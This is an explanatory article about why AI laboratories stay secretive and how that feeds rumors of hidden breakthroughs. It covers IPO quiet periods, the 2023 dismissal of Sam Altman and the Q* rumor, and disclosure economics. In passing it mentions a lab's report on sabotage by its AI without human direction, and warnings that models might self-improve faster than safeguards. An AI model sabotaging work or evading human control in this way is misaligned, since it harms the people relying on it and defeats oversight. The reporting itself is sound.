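# How secrecy at AI laboratories feeds rumors of hidden breakthroughs

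## What AI laboratories keep secret and how outsiders try to find out

AI laboratories are companies that train large AI models and usually sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. Both publish research and safety reports, but outsiders see only part of their work. A laboratory may use a model internally before offering it to others, or never offer it.

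A governance event is a visible decision about how a laboratory is run or what it releases, such as the firing of a chief executive, a researcher's resignation, a delayed release, or a choice to keep a finished model in-house. The most famous is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. When a company gives little or no explanation for such a decision, outsiders come up with their own. A popular guess is that the laboratory has a remarkable hidden capability, meaning something its systems can do that outsiders have not seen. People usually attribute this capability to an unreleased model, which the laboratory has trained but not offered to the public.

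### What stays inside

The most basic secret is that a model exists. On September 8, 2026, at a briefing about a mathematical result, OpenAI volunteered that it had begun training a new model eleven days earlier. It told reporters that the model was significantly more powerful than Astra, OpenAI's strongest public release at the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

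A laboratory can also announce a model and then withhold it. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, the first model it publicly judged too risky for general release. OpenAI placed a narrower restriction on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that field. In both cases outsiders knew that a capability existed but had to rely mostly on the company's account of how strong it was.

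Laboratories disclose even less about how they build models and how training turns out. *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay critical of the company, was written after co-founder Ilya Sutskever left, when GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year. It still calls the model's architecture "rumored".

AI laboratories disclose safety findings and the reasons for internal decisions unevenly. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic published a "sabotage report" on the harm its AI might do without human direction, while OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which it had set up to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. The public learned of OpenAI's decision from Casey Newton, a technology columnist, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

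### Why laboratories hold it back

Competition explains much of this secrecy. Knowing that an approach works helps rivals a great deal, even if they don't know the details. *Is OpenAI OK?* bases this point on the history of scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. Most rivals ignored the early results until well after GPT-3, but once the method had been shown to work, anyone with enough money could follow. A laboratory that reveals a surprising success therefore shows rivals which approach to pursue. The argument is weaker for a bigger model of a familiar kind, since rivals will already assume that one is coming.

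Laboratories also have to consider theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has most of what is needed to run the model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and technology companies racing toward transformative AI. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. Players risk nothing real by stealing, so the games are evidence of what people expect rivals to try, but only weak evidence of how often theft succeeds. Laboratories still have reason to be cautious, because thieves can learn from an announcement which model is worth stealing.

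Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and some also sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticize the company. Non-disparagement agreements matter for rumors because they can silence former employees who have no technical secrets to tell. *Is OpenAI OK?* describes OpenAI staff who were watched for leaks and knew that management wanted to gag those who left. It says management could also confiscate their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or forbid them to sell it. Altman said he had not known about the terms, but the essay argues that staff would fear retaliation whether or not they believed him. In May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement promise. According to the essay, it could still block sales as of July 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot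 easily tell whether a former employee who stays silent has nothing to disclose or fears the consequences of speaking.

Legal risk also gives laboratories a reason to keep announcements short, since a longer one contains more that others can dispute. A dismissed executive can contest the stated reason for the dismissal, and a regulator can ask why a company kept using a model internally when it thought the model was too dangerous to sell.

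### Share offerings and the quiet period

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. US law restricts how a company may promote those shares outside the official documents, and this restriction now applies to both companies. People call the time when these limits apply the "quiet period", a term that federal securities law does not define.

Securities Lawyer 101 (2025) divides the process into three periods. Before the public filing, any offer of shares is unlawful. A waiting period then lasts until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, declares the registration effective. Some limits continue for about 25 more days.

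The SEC may count even statements about the growth of a company or its industry as an "offer", according to *Communications during the IPO Process* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. If it does, it can delay the offering, and buyers may gain the right to undo their purchases. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, advises directors, large investors and employees to observe the limits too. It adds that the SEC has never fixed when the restrictions start, though lawyers widely take it to be when a company decides to go public. An executive who hints on a podcast that an unreleased model will transform the business is therefore taking a risk, possibly months before any filing.

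Anthropic is nearly through the process. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration, but did not give a price or a number of shares. It filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, including 147 million that the underwriters had an option to buy. The final 25-day period, counted from the day before trading began, ends around December 13, so the company is probably still in it in early December 2026. As a listed company, it must also report regularly.

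OpenAI, which is further back in the process, disclosed its own confidential filing on June 8, 2026. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. In November, it was still expected to list in 2027, according to a CNBC report carried in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Until OpenAI files publicly, it remains in the period when the rules are tightest.

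The quiet period before an IPO accounts for less of this silence than people often suppose. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a post on a personal finance blog, describes Anthropic as "legally prevented from telling you anything", which overstates the rule. The restrictions concern the selling of shares, and Anthropic and OpenAI both kept talking about their products. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models while it was preparing its prospectus, as Axios reported, and OpenAI told reporters about the model it was training three months after its confidential filing. A pending IPO is a better explanation for a refusal to discuss growth than for a refusal to say why a researcher left.

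### How fragments get out

Friar's remarks to employees reached the press. OpenAI seems to expect such leaks. When it announced a confidential filing, it gave its reason in a sentence that became the headline of an Associated Press article, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

Resignations are a more public source of clues. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left with a long public post accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Nolan reported that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee,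 the more concerned they are." These statements are about where the technology is heading, and none describes a particular unreleased system, but a reader who already suspects that one exists can easily take them as testimony that it does.

Short posts leave even more room for speculation. In February 2026 an OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios quoted the line alongside that week's departures and warnings. The word "finally" makes a reader wonder what had changed, which Pham doesn't explain in that sentence.

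Research results give firmer evidence. When a laboratory announces a mathematical result and attributes it only to "one of our models", outsiders can check the mathematics but not the system. If the result is correct, they know the laboratory has something that can do at least this much. They still don't know how many attempts failed, what the successful one cost, how much people helped, or whether a model already on sale could have done the same.

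Official documents are the slowest and most carefully worded source. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public filing for its IPO, describe who holds power over the company. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outsiders will at least know who chose the directors if Anthropic's board ever dismisses a chief executive.

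Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. The company also warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Even so, Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot". Hubinger's post had appeared about seven weeks earlier. Readers who compare it with the filing have some reason to think the official account is incomplete, but no way of knowing what is missing.

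### Who is listening

The public hears most of this secondhand. The biggest AI story of that February week was a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer that compared the moment to the eve of the pandemic. It drew 56 million views in 36 hours, according to Axios.

OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors that growth will justify enormous spending, and regulators that they are being prudent. Axios expected their public statements to swing between optimism and caution as a result. Calling a model too dangerous to release can serve both purposes, because it warns regulators about the model while advertising its power to investors. Nolan suggested that Anthropic's decision on Mythos could benefit the company in the long run. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators of the tabletop games saw similar behavior, with firms stressing safety to governments but often neglecting it internally.

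Forecasters, who put numerical probabilities on future events, look for any evidence that should change their estimates. Some trade on prediction markets, where prices reflect what people are willing to bet. Rival laboratories have the most at stake, since they may decide how fast to move based on a hint of progress elsewhere. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first".

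### How far news should move a belief

All these audiences must decide how much a fragment of information should change their minds. Probability theory has a standard answer. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterward. The likelihood ratio connects them by measuring how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

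Take a woman who notices a parcel still lying on her neighbor's step at night and wonders whether he is away. He travels a lot, and is away on 20 evenings in 100, so her prior is 20 percent. When he is away, a parcel sits out on 60 percent of evenings. When he is home, he sometimes forgets one, on 10 percent of evenings. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Of 100 evenings, then, 12 have a parcel outside and the neighbor away (60 percent of 20), and 8 have a parcel outside and the neighbor at home (10 percent of 80). Her posterior is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. In terms of odds the rule is

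posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

which here turns odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4. Had she noticed only that his windows were dark at three in the morning, which is about as likely either way, the ratio would have been close to 1 and her belief should hardly have moved.

Information about AI laboratories is often missing for reasons unrelated to whether the news is good or bad. When Anthropic's October filing lacked full third-quarter results, some people claimed that the company was hiding them. Mowshowitz answered that 26 days after the quarter's end was too soon to prepare statements to the required standard, and predicted that the figures would appear in the next amendment. If he was right, a company with excellent results would have left them out too, so their absence was almost no evidence that they were bad. The Milwaukee Sun reported that by November the prospectus gave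 revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year.

Resignations also need careful interpretation because dramatic ones are not uncommon in the industry, as Nolan pointed out. If researchers quit in protest about as often in ordinary months as after a breakthrough, one more departure is weak evidence of a breakthrough, however alarming the resignation letter.

Rumors of hidden breakthroughs tend to start when a laboratory makes a visible decision and explains little about it. Outsiders infer a cause, and some of them pass the inference on as a rumor, an unverified claim that people share while trying to make sense of an unclear situation. The rumor spreads to people who do not know that it began as a guess, and a rival laboratory may speed up its own work because of it. A denial, an explanation or the release of the model may later correct the rumor, but by then the rival may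 already have acted.

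## The 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman and the Q* rumor

The firing of Sam Altman is the best-documented example of this process. OpenAI's board explained the decision in two sentences. Within a day people were speculating about a secret breakthrough, and within a week anonymous sources had given its name as Q*. Most of the people behind the decision later testified under oath in a lawsuit, so readers can now compare the rumor with that testimony.

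### The announcement of November 17

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board said it had lost confidence in Altman after a "deliberative review process" found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work.

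Four directors had decided to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, rather than to investors. OpenAI uses the term AGI for autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

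The announcement gave no example of anything Altman had concealed, so readers could not tell whether the trouble concerned money, a product, his private life or something in the laboratory. But much of the directors' quoted statement was about the AGI mission. Anyone who knew that the board existed partly to keep dangerous AI off the market could reasonably wonder whether it had just tried to do so.

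### Guesses before any report

On Saturday morning The Information (2023), a technology news site, reported on an internal memo that attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance". This narrowed the possibilities a little, but people kept guessing. That afternoon Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, described a leading theory that directors who worried about AI's dangers had fired a chief executive who was in a hurry to sell it. A Bloomberg source had described clashes over the pace of development and how to limit harm, which gave the theory some support.

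The same day, Dan Siroker, an entrepreneur, predicted on X that OpenAI staff had recently demonstrated "either a machine that showed consciousness or AGI" and that Altman had been slow to tell the board. The Washington Examiner quoted the post in an article about people who suspected that OpenAI had built AGI and was hiding it.

These people relied partly on Altman's own words. On November 16, the day before the firing, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room within the past couple of weeks as OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". But on November 1, when students at Cambridge asked how to make an AGI, he had answered, "We need another breakthrough." Something important may have happened between the two remarks, or Altman may have talked up the research to heads of state and been more careful with students.

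By Monday the theory had reached the business press. Fast Company asked in a headline whether an AGI breakthrough had caused the drama, and the Pixel Envy blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* criticized the article for relying only on unnamed people posting on X. The same day, Emmett Shear, who had just replaced Murati as interim chief, wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted taking part in the removal. More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and late on Tuesday, November 21, Altman regained his job.

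### The Q* reports

On Wednesday night, a day after Altman's return, Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two unnamed people told Reuters that several researchers had written to the directors before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the two described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve certain math problems when given enormous computing power. It worked at the level of a grade-school student, but some at OpenAI thought it might be a step toward AGI, because a math problem has one right answer and a program that only predicts plausible words will often miss it.

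The Information published its own report that night and later called it "a tad more circumspect" than the Reuters one. The report focused on the model, which could solve math problems it had not seen before.

Reuters cautioned that it had not seen the letter, that the researchers said to have written it had not replied to its questions, and that it could not check what Q* could do. Its sources described the letter as only one item on a longer list of grievances. The first headline was bolder, and the article's web address still contains the claim that a letter "precipitated" the ouster. By the next morning, Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, was telling readers that the letter had informed the directors about Q*. The revised Reuters text mentions the letter and the project together but does not explicitly say that the letter told the directors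 about Q*.

Reuters first reported that Murati had told employees the letter led to the board's action. OpenAI disputed only this claim. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held Bolton told the technology site The Verge that Murati "told employees what the media reports were about" but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". The statement left open whether Q* existed, whether anyone had written a letter, and whether either had anything to do with the firing.

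The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) also cited a different, unnamed person, who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Readers could easily mistake this for a denial that Q* existed. *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarized the news of Q* and added, "It was then refuted." Nobody had refuted the existence of Q*, though one anonymous person had contradicted two others about the letter and its effect.

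A week after the reports, The Verge interviewed Altman and Murati and asked about Q*. Altman said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* also quoted this reply. Murati, asked whether the week's events would change OpenAI's approach to safety, replied, "No. This has nothing to do with safety."

### "What did Ilya see?"

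Late on Thursday, November 23, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Within hours Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and by then owned a rival, agreed that "something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam" and asked what it was. *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) pointed out that Andreessen had until then made fun of people who fear AI. Musk had been pressing for an explanation since the weekend and had replied "Exactly" to a user who suspected a "bombshell variable" unknown to the public.

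When Sutskever publicly expressed regret that Monday, he did not indicate whether he had acted because of something frightening he had seen or for the same reasons anyone on a board might fall out with a chief executive. People who asked "What did Ilya see?" assumed the former, which was natural because he was the company's leading scientist and had spent months warning about powerful AI.

### What the people involved said later

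When Toner formally left the board at the end of November 2023, she wrote in a short public statement that the decision to fire Altman had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. She gave her first long interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. She accused Altman of withholding information for years and, in some cases, "outright lying", and said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed. The directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman at the time.

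The fullest evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not have to decide why the board fired Altman, but lawyers for both sides questioned the participants about the firing.

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 1, 2025, describes a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. Several directors had left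 by the autumn of 2023, which made a vote possible.

By his own account, Sutskever had mostly seen screenshots about management. He also admitted that he had relied on Murati's word for several accusations without checking them with the people concerned, and said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

McCauley's testimony supplied the kind of detail missing from the original announcement. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reproduced an exchange in which a lawyer listed six matters and McCauley agreed that each had counted:

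- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey.
- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without safety board review.
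- He had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT.
- He had falsely reported McCauley as saying that Toner should leave the board.
- He had wrongly claimed that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review.

The lawyer chose the items, so the list may be incomplete. Toner described another grievance in her deposition, that Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund and had not told the board. None of these matters involves a new discovery, but several involve safety procedures, so Murati's "nothing to do with safety" was too sweeping. The directors complained that they could not trust what Altman told them, including some of what he said about safety checks on products that OpenAI was releasing or testing.

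Witnesses at the 2026 trial gave much the same account. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). Murati testified that Altman had once falsely told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Altman denied being dishonest. Explaining the firing depends on what the directors believed, and the testimony is much better evidence of that than of whether they were right about Altman.

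### Whether Q* existed, and what became of it

In the popular version of the story, OpenAI had a project called Q*, researchers wrote to the board about it, and the board fired Altman because of it. The evidence that the project existed is strong. Two news organizations described it on the same night, and Altman called the reports a "leak", which suggests that the project was real. OpenAI never denied that it existed.

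Later events strengthen the case further. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, which people inside the company had previously called Q*. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which press reports had by then identified with Strawberry. It was the first of OpenAI's "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering.

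The technical descriptions of Q* also partly match o1. The Information's original article traced Q* to research that Sutskever led and that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor built on. It also described an earlier OpenAI project, begun in 2021, whose team thought language models would do better at hard problems if they had more time and computing power to respond. That fairly describes how o1 differs from earlier chatbots. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that work. Math suits this method because a computer can check the answers.

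It is unclear how much of Q* survived in o1. The link between the names rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not publish a history of Q* when it released o1. A popular guess among outsiders, based only on the name, was that Q* combined Q-learning, a way of learning by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a set of options. OpenAI's description of o1 mentions reinforcement learning in general, but not Q-learning or A*.

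The people who thought Q* was a promising way to teach models to reason were therefore roughly right, ten months before the public could try a reasoning model. The larger rumor, that OpenAI had achieved AGI, was wrong. A model that does grade-school math is not AGI, and nothing in the later record suggests that OpenAI was hiding a finished AGI in November 2023. At the time, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, mocked the excitement in a reply to a screenshot in which Microsoft's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, denied that Australia exists.

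### Whether researchers sent the board a letter

The evidence here is much weaker. Two people told Reuters that there was a letter, and one told The Verge that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough. All three were anonymous, so readers can't tell which of them was in a position to know. Having two sources against one doesn't settle the question, because both Reuters sources could have heard about the letter from the same colleague.

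Nobody has published the letter or come forward as its author. This meant little in 2023, when staff had good reasons to stay quiet, but it is more significant now that the court has released thousands of pages of evidence. Heath, whom Pixel Envy credits with reporting the original denial, went through those pages for details of the firing and mentioned no such letter. The released depositions are only partial, so this does not prove that the letter never existed.

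Both sets of sources could have been honest. Researchers may have written a letter that reached only one director, or none. Or someone may have heard that the board had received an alarming document from a scientist and assumed that the alarm was about science. Sutskever's memo was such a document, and very few people had seen it because he sent it by a form of disappearing email. This second explanation is a guess that fits the timing but not the claim that several researchers had signed the letter. On present evidence, it is more likely than not that the board never received a letter about Q*, though staff may well have expressed some concern in writing.

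### Whether Q* caused the firing

Q* was almost certainly not the main cause. Toner publicly denied the breakthrough theory, and the sworn testimony from her, McCauley and Sutskever was about candor and management. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This would be weak evidence on its own, because the new board was friendlier to Altman than the old one and published only a summary. But it is more credible because Altman's opponents gave a similar explanation, despite agreeing with the new board on very little else.

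The former directors also had something to gain from the Q* story, but they have rejected it every time. Many people had mocked them for firing a successful chief executive for no apparent reason, and a dangerous discovery would have made the decision look principled.

Sutskever wanted Altman out by November 2022 at the latest, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Information dated the research advance behind Q* to 2023, so the advance cannot have started the plan to remove him. It could in principle have sped up the plan, but the change in the board's membership and the dispute over Toner's paper already explain the timing of the vote.

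The weaker claim that Q* was one factor in the dismissal is harder to rule out. Reuters' sources listed the letter among other grievances, and a director who had stopped trusting Altman might well have worried more after hearing about a strong new result. Sutskever's remark about safe AGI shows that he was thinking about the stakes of the technology. But the directors' other reasons would have been enough without Q*.

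### What the board could have said

The board could have given examples without disclosing anything about its research. ChatGPT had been public for a year, so revealing that the directors had not known about the launch in advance would have helped no competitor, and neither would revealing who owned the startup fund. Even without examples, the board could have added that no research result had played a part in its decision. That would have been true on the directors' later account, and it would have addressed the guess that Siroker posted the next day.

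The directors had several reasons to keep quiet. Before the vote, Sutskever feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, he would find a way to make them "disappear". He sent his memos by self-deleting email because they might leak. According to Hagey's reporting, the directors remained reluctant to explain themselves after the firing. Much of their evidence had come from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and detailed accusations would have pointed to her as the source. Some of the evidence was also secondhand, and Altman could have contested it.

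The board was also unprepared. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and someone who expects little reaction will see little need to explain a decision in detail. When employees did react strongly, he switched sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the firing would have held if Murati, Sutskever and the other directors had been open about their reasons from the start. That is plausible but hard to test. Employees had large financial stakes in the company and a ready offer from Microsoft, so a list of misleading statements about safety reviews might not have changed many minds. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*, published when Hagey's book came out, asked whether knowing the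 reasons at the time would have mattered. It may not have changed whether Altman kept his job, but it is more likely to have affected the rumor, because the people asking what Sutskever had seen would have had an answer to argue with.

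## What people infer when a laboratory says nothing

Many people who suspected a secret breakthrough in November 2023 treated the OpenAI board's silence as a clue. That reasoning can be sound, because silence is evidence for a claim if the silent party is more likely to keep quiet when the claim is true than when it is false. Economists have studied what people can infer from silence for more than forty years, mostly in dealings between buyers and sellers. They usually start from a case in which others can infer everything the silent party is withholding.

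### How silence can give everything away

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does and earns more when she buys more. He can withhold facts but cannot misreport them, perhaps because she can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

Suppose products come in five equally common quality grades, from 1 to 5, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would earn more by revealing their grades, so they do. The remaining grades average 2, so sellers with a 3 reveal theirs too. The 1s and 2s that are left average 1.5, which gives sellers with a 2 the same reason to speak. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can safely assume that a silent seller has the worst product. Economists call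 this process unraveling.

Milgrom's proof gets to the same result without going grade by grade. A seller can always reveal everything, in which case the buyer's estimate equals the true value. He will therefore never choose a report that leaves her with a lower estimate than that, so for every seller

buyer's estimate ≥ true value.

A buyer who understands sellers' motives makes estimates that are right on average. If none of them is too low, none can be too high either, and no seller has managed to hide anything that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He credits essentially the same argument to another economist, Sanford Grossman, whose paper on warranties also appeared in 1981.

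This reasoning fits some of what AI laboratories publish. A company that sells a model wants customers to think well of the model, and it can back up a good test score by letting them run the test. If a launch announcement leaves out a test that every competitor reports, customers should suspect a poor result. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The seller then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. It is reasonable to read a table of selected scores the same way.

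### Why silence usually hides something

Unlike most buyers, the buyer in Milgrom's model can check both each fact the seller reports and the seller's claim to have reported everything, so she always notices when the seller is holding something back. The seller also loses nothing by disclosing. Two accounting theorists showed what happens without these assumptions.

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia assumed that disclosure has a cost. For example, a firm that publishes a figure may help its competitors. Suppose that revealing a grade costs a seller 0.75. A seller with a 2 would be left with 1.25 if he revealed it, but gets 1.5 if he stays silent along with the 1s, so he says nothing. A seller with a 3 still reveals his grade and is left with 2.25. Buyers can no longer conclude that a silent seller has the worst product, because he may have a slightly better one that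 isn't worth the cost of revealing.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), assumed instead that outsiders do not know whether the firm has anything to disclose. Suppose half of all sellers have never had their product graded and cannot prove it. Their products are average, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 can pass as ungraded by staying silent. Buyers who hear nothing now expect a grade of about 2.6, well above what those sellers' products deserve. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken find that under the same kind of uncertainty, senders always withhold something. They reveal good news completely and keep quiet about bad news, and the audience can't distinguish bad news from no news.

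Both problems affect AI laboratories. An announcement can show rivals which line of research to follow, and a laboratory that has just finished training a model may not yet know what it can do. Silence from a laboratory is therefore weaker evidence than silence from Milgrom's salesman.

### An experiment on reading silence

These theories assume that the audience reasons well. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game much like the five-grades example. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, the receiver. The sender could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If everyone had reasoned as Milgrom's players do, receivers would have guessed 1 whenever the sender showed nothing.

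Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they had not seen. If senders hide only the 1s and 2s, the right response to a blank is 1.5, and a receiver who guesses 2 or more is guessing too high. Receivers' guesses were close to their stated beliefs, so the errors came from those beliefs rather than from careless play. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, and those who expected high guesses withheld more. The lack of skepticism appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

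For AI, the experiment is most relevant to ordinary bad news. It suggests that customers and investors will be too forgiving when a laboratory leaves out a weak test score or a troubling safety result. Outsiders also rarely get the feedback that would correct this, because what a laboratory withheld may not come out for years, if ever.

The experiment does not show that people react too little to silence about breakthroughs. Its receivers knew there was a number between 1 and 5 and that the sender wanted them to guess high. People watching an AI laboratory often don't know whether it has a secret. They also have to work out what the laboratory wants them to believe, because the same silence can mean opposite things depending on what that is.

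### When silence looks like strength

A laboratory that wants to impress investors has every reason to announce a breakthrough, so its silence naturally suggests that it doesn't have one. But a laboratory may also want to keep rivals from copying a discovery, or regulators from asking about it, and in that case a laboratory with a breakthrough has the most reason to keep quiet. People who have this motive in mind will take silence as a sign of a breakthrough.

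In Verrecchia's model, speaking costs every firm the same amount, so the firms with the best news still speak. Suppose instead, using the same five grades, that speaking costs nothing except for firms with a 5, whose discovery is so valuable to competitors that they never reveal it. Firms with a 3 or a 4 speak, and the 1s, 2s and 5s stay silent. The silent firms' average grade is slightly below the middle, but each of them is either weak or the best in the field. Two observers who agree on all of this could still have very different suspicions about a particular silent laboratory, depending on whether they think of the 1s or the 5s.

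Unraveling in the sales model also depends on the honest party having evidence to produce, which a laboratory without a breakthrough lacks. A laboratory can prove that it has a breakthrough by demonstrating the system, but nothing it shows to outsiders rules out another model on another cluster of computers. A laboratory with nothing to hide can therefore only deny the rumor, and one with something to hide could issue the same denial.

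### From 5 percent to 24 percent

An example with invented numbers shows how much silence might change a careful observer's estimate. Suppose that in 2,000 situations where a laboratory might have a hidden breakthrough, it has one in 5 percent, which is the prior. A senior executive is then dismissed without explanation in 20 percent of the cases with a breakthrough and 10 percent of those without. When reporters ask whether a breakthrough was the reason, laboratories that have one refuse to answer 90 percent of the time, and laboratories without one refuse 30 percent of the time. The rest deny it, some of them falsely.

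| Invented cases | Breakthrough | No breakthrough | Share with a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Unexplained dismissal | 20 | 190 | 9.5% |
| Dismissal, then a refusal to answer | 18 | 57 | 24% |
| Dismissal, then a denial | 2 | 133 | 1.5% |

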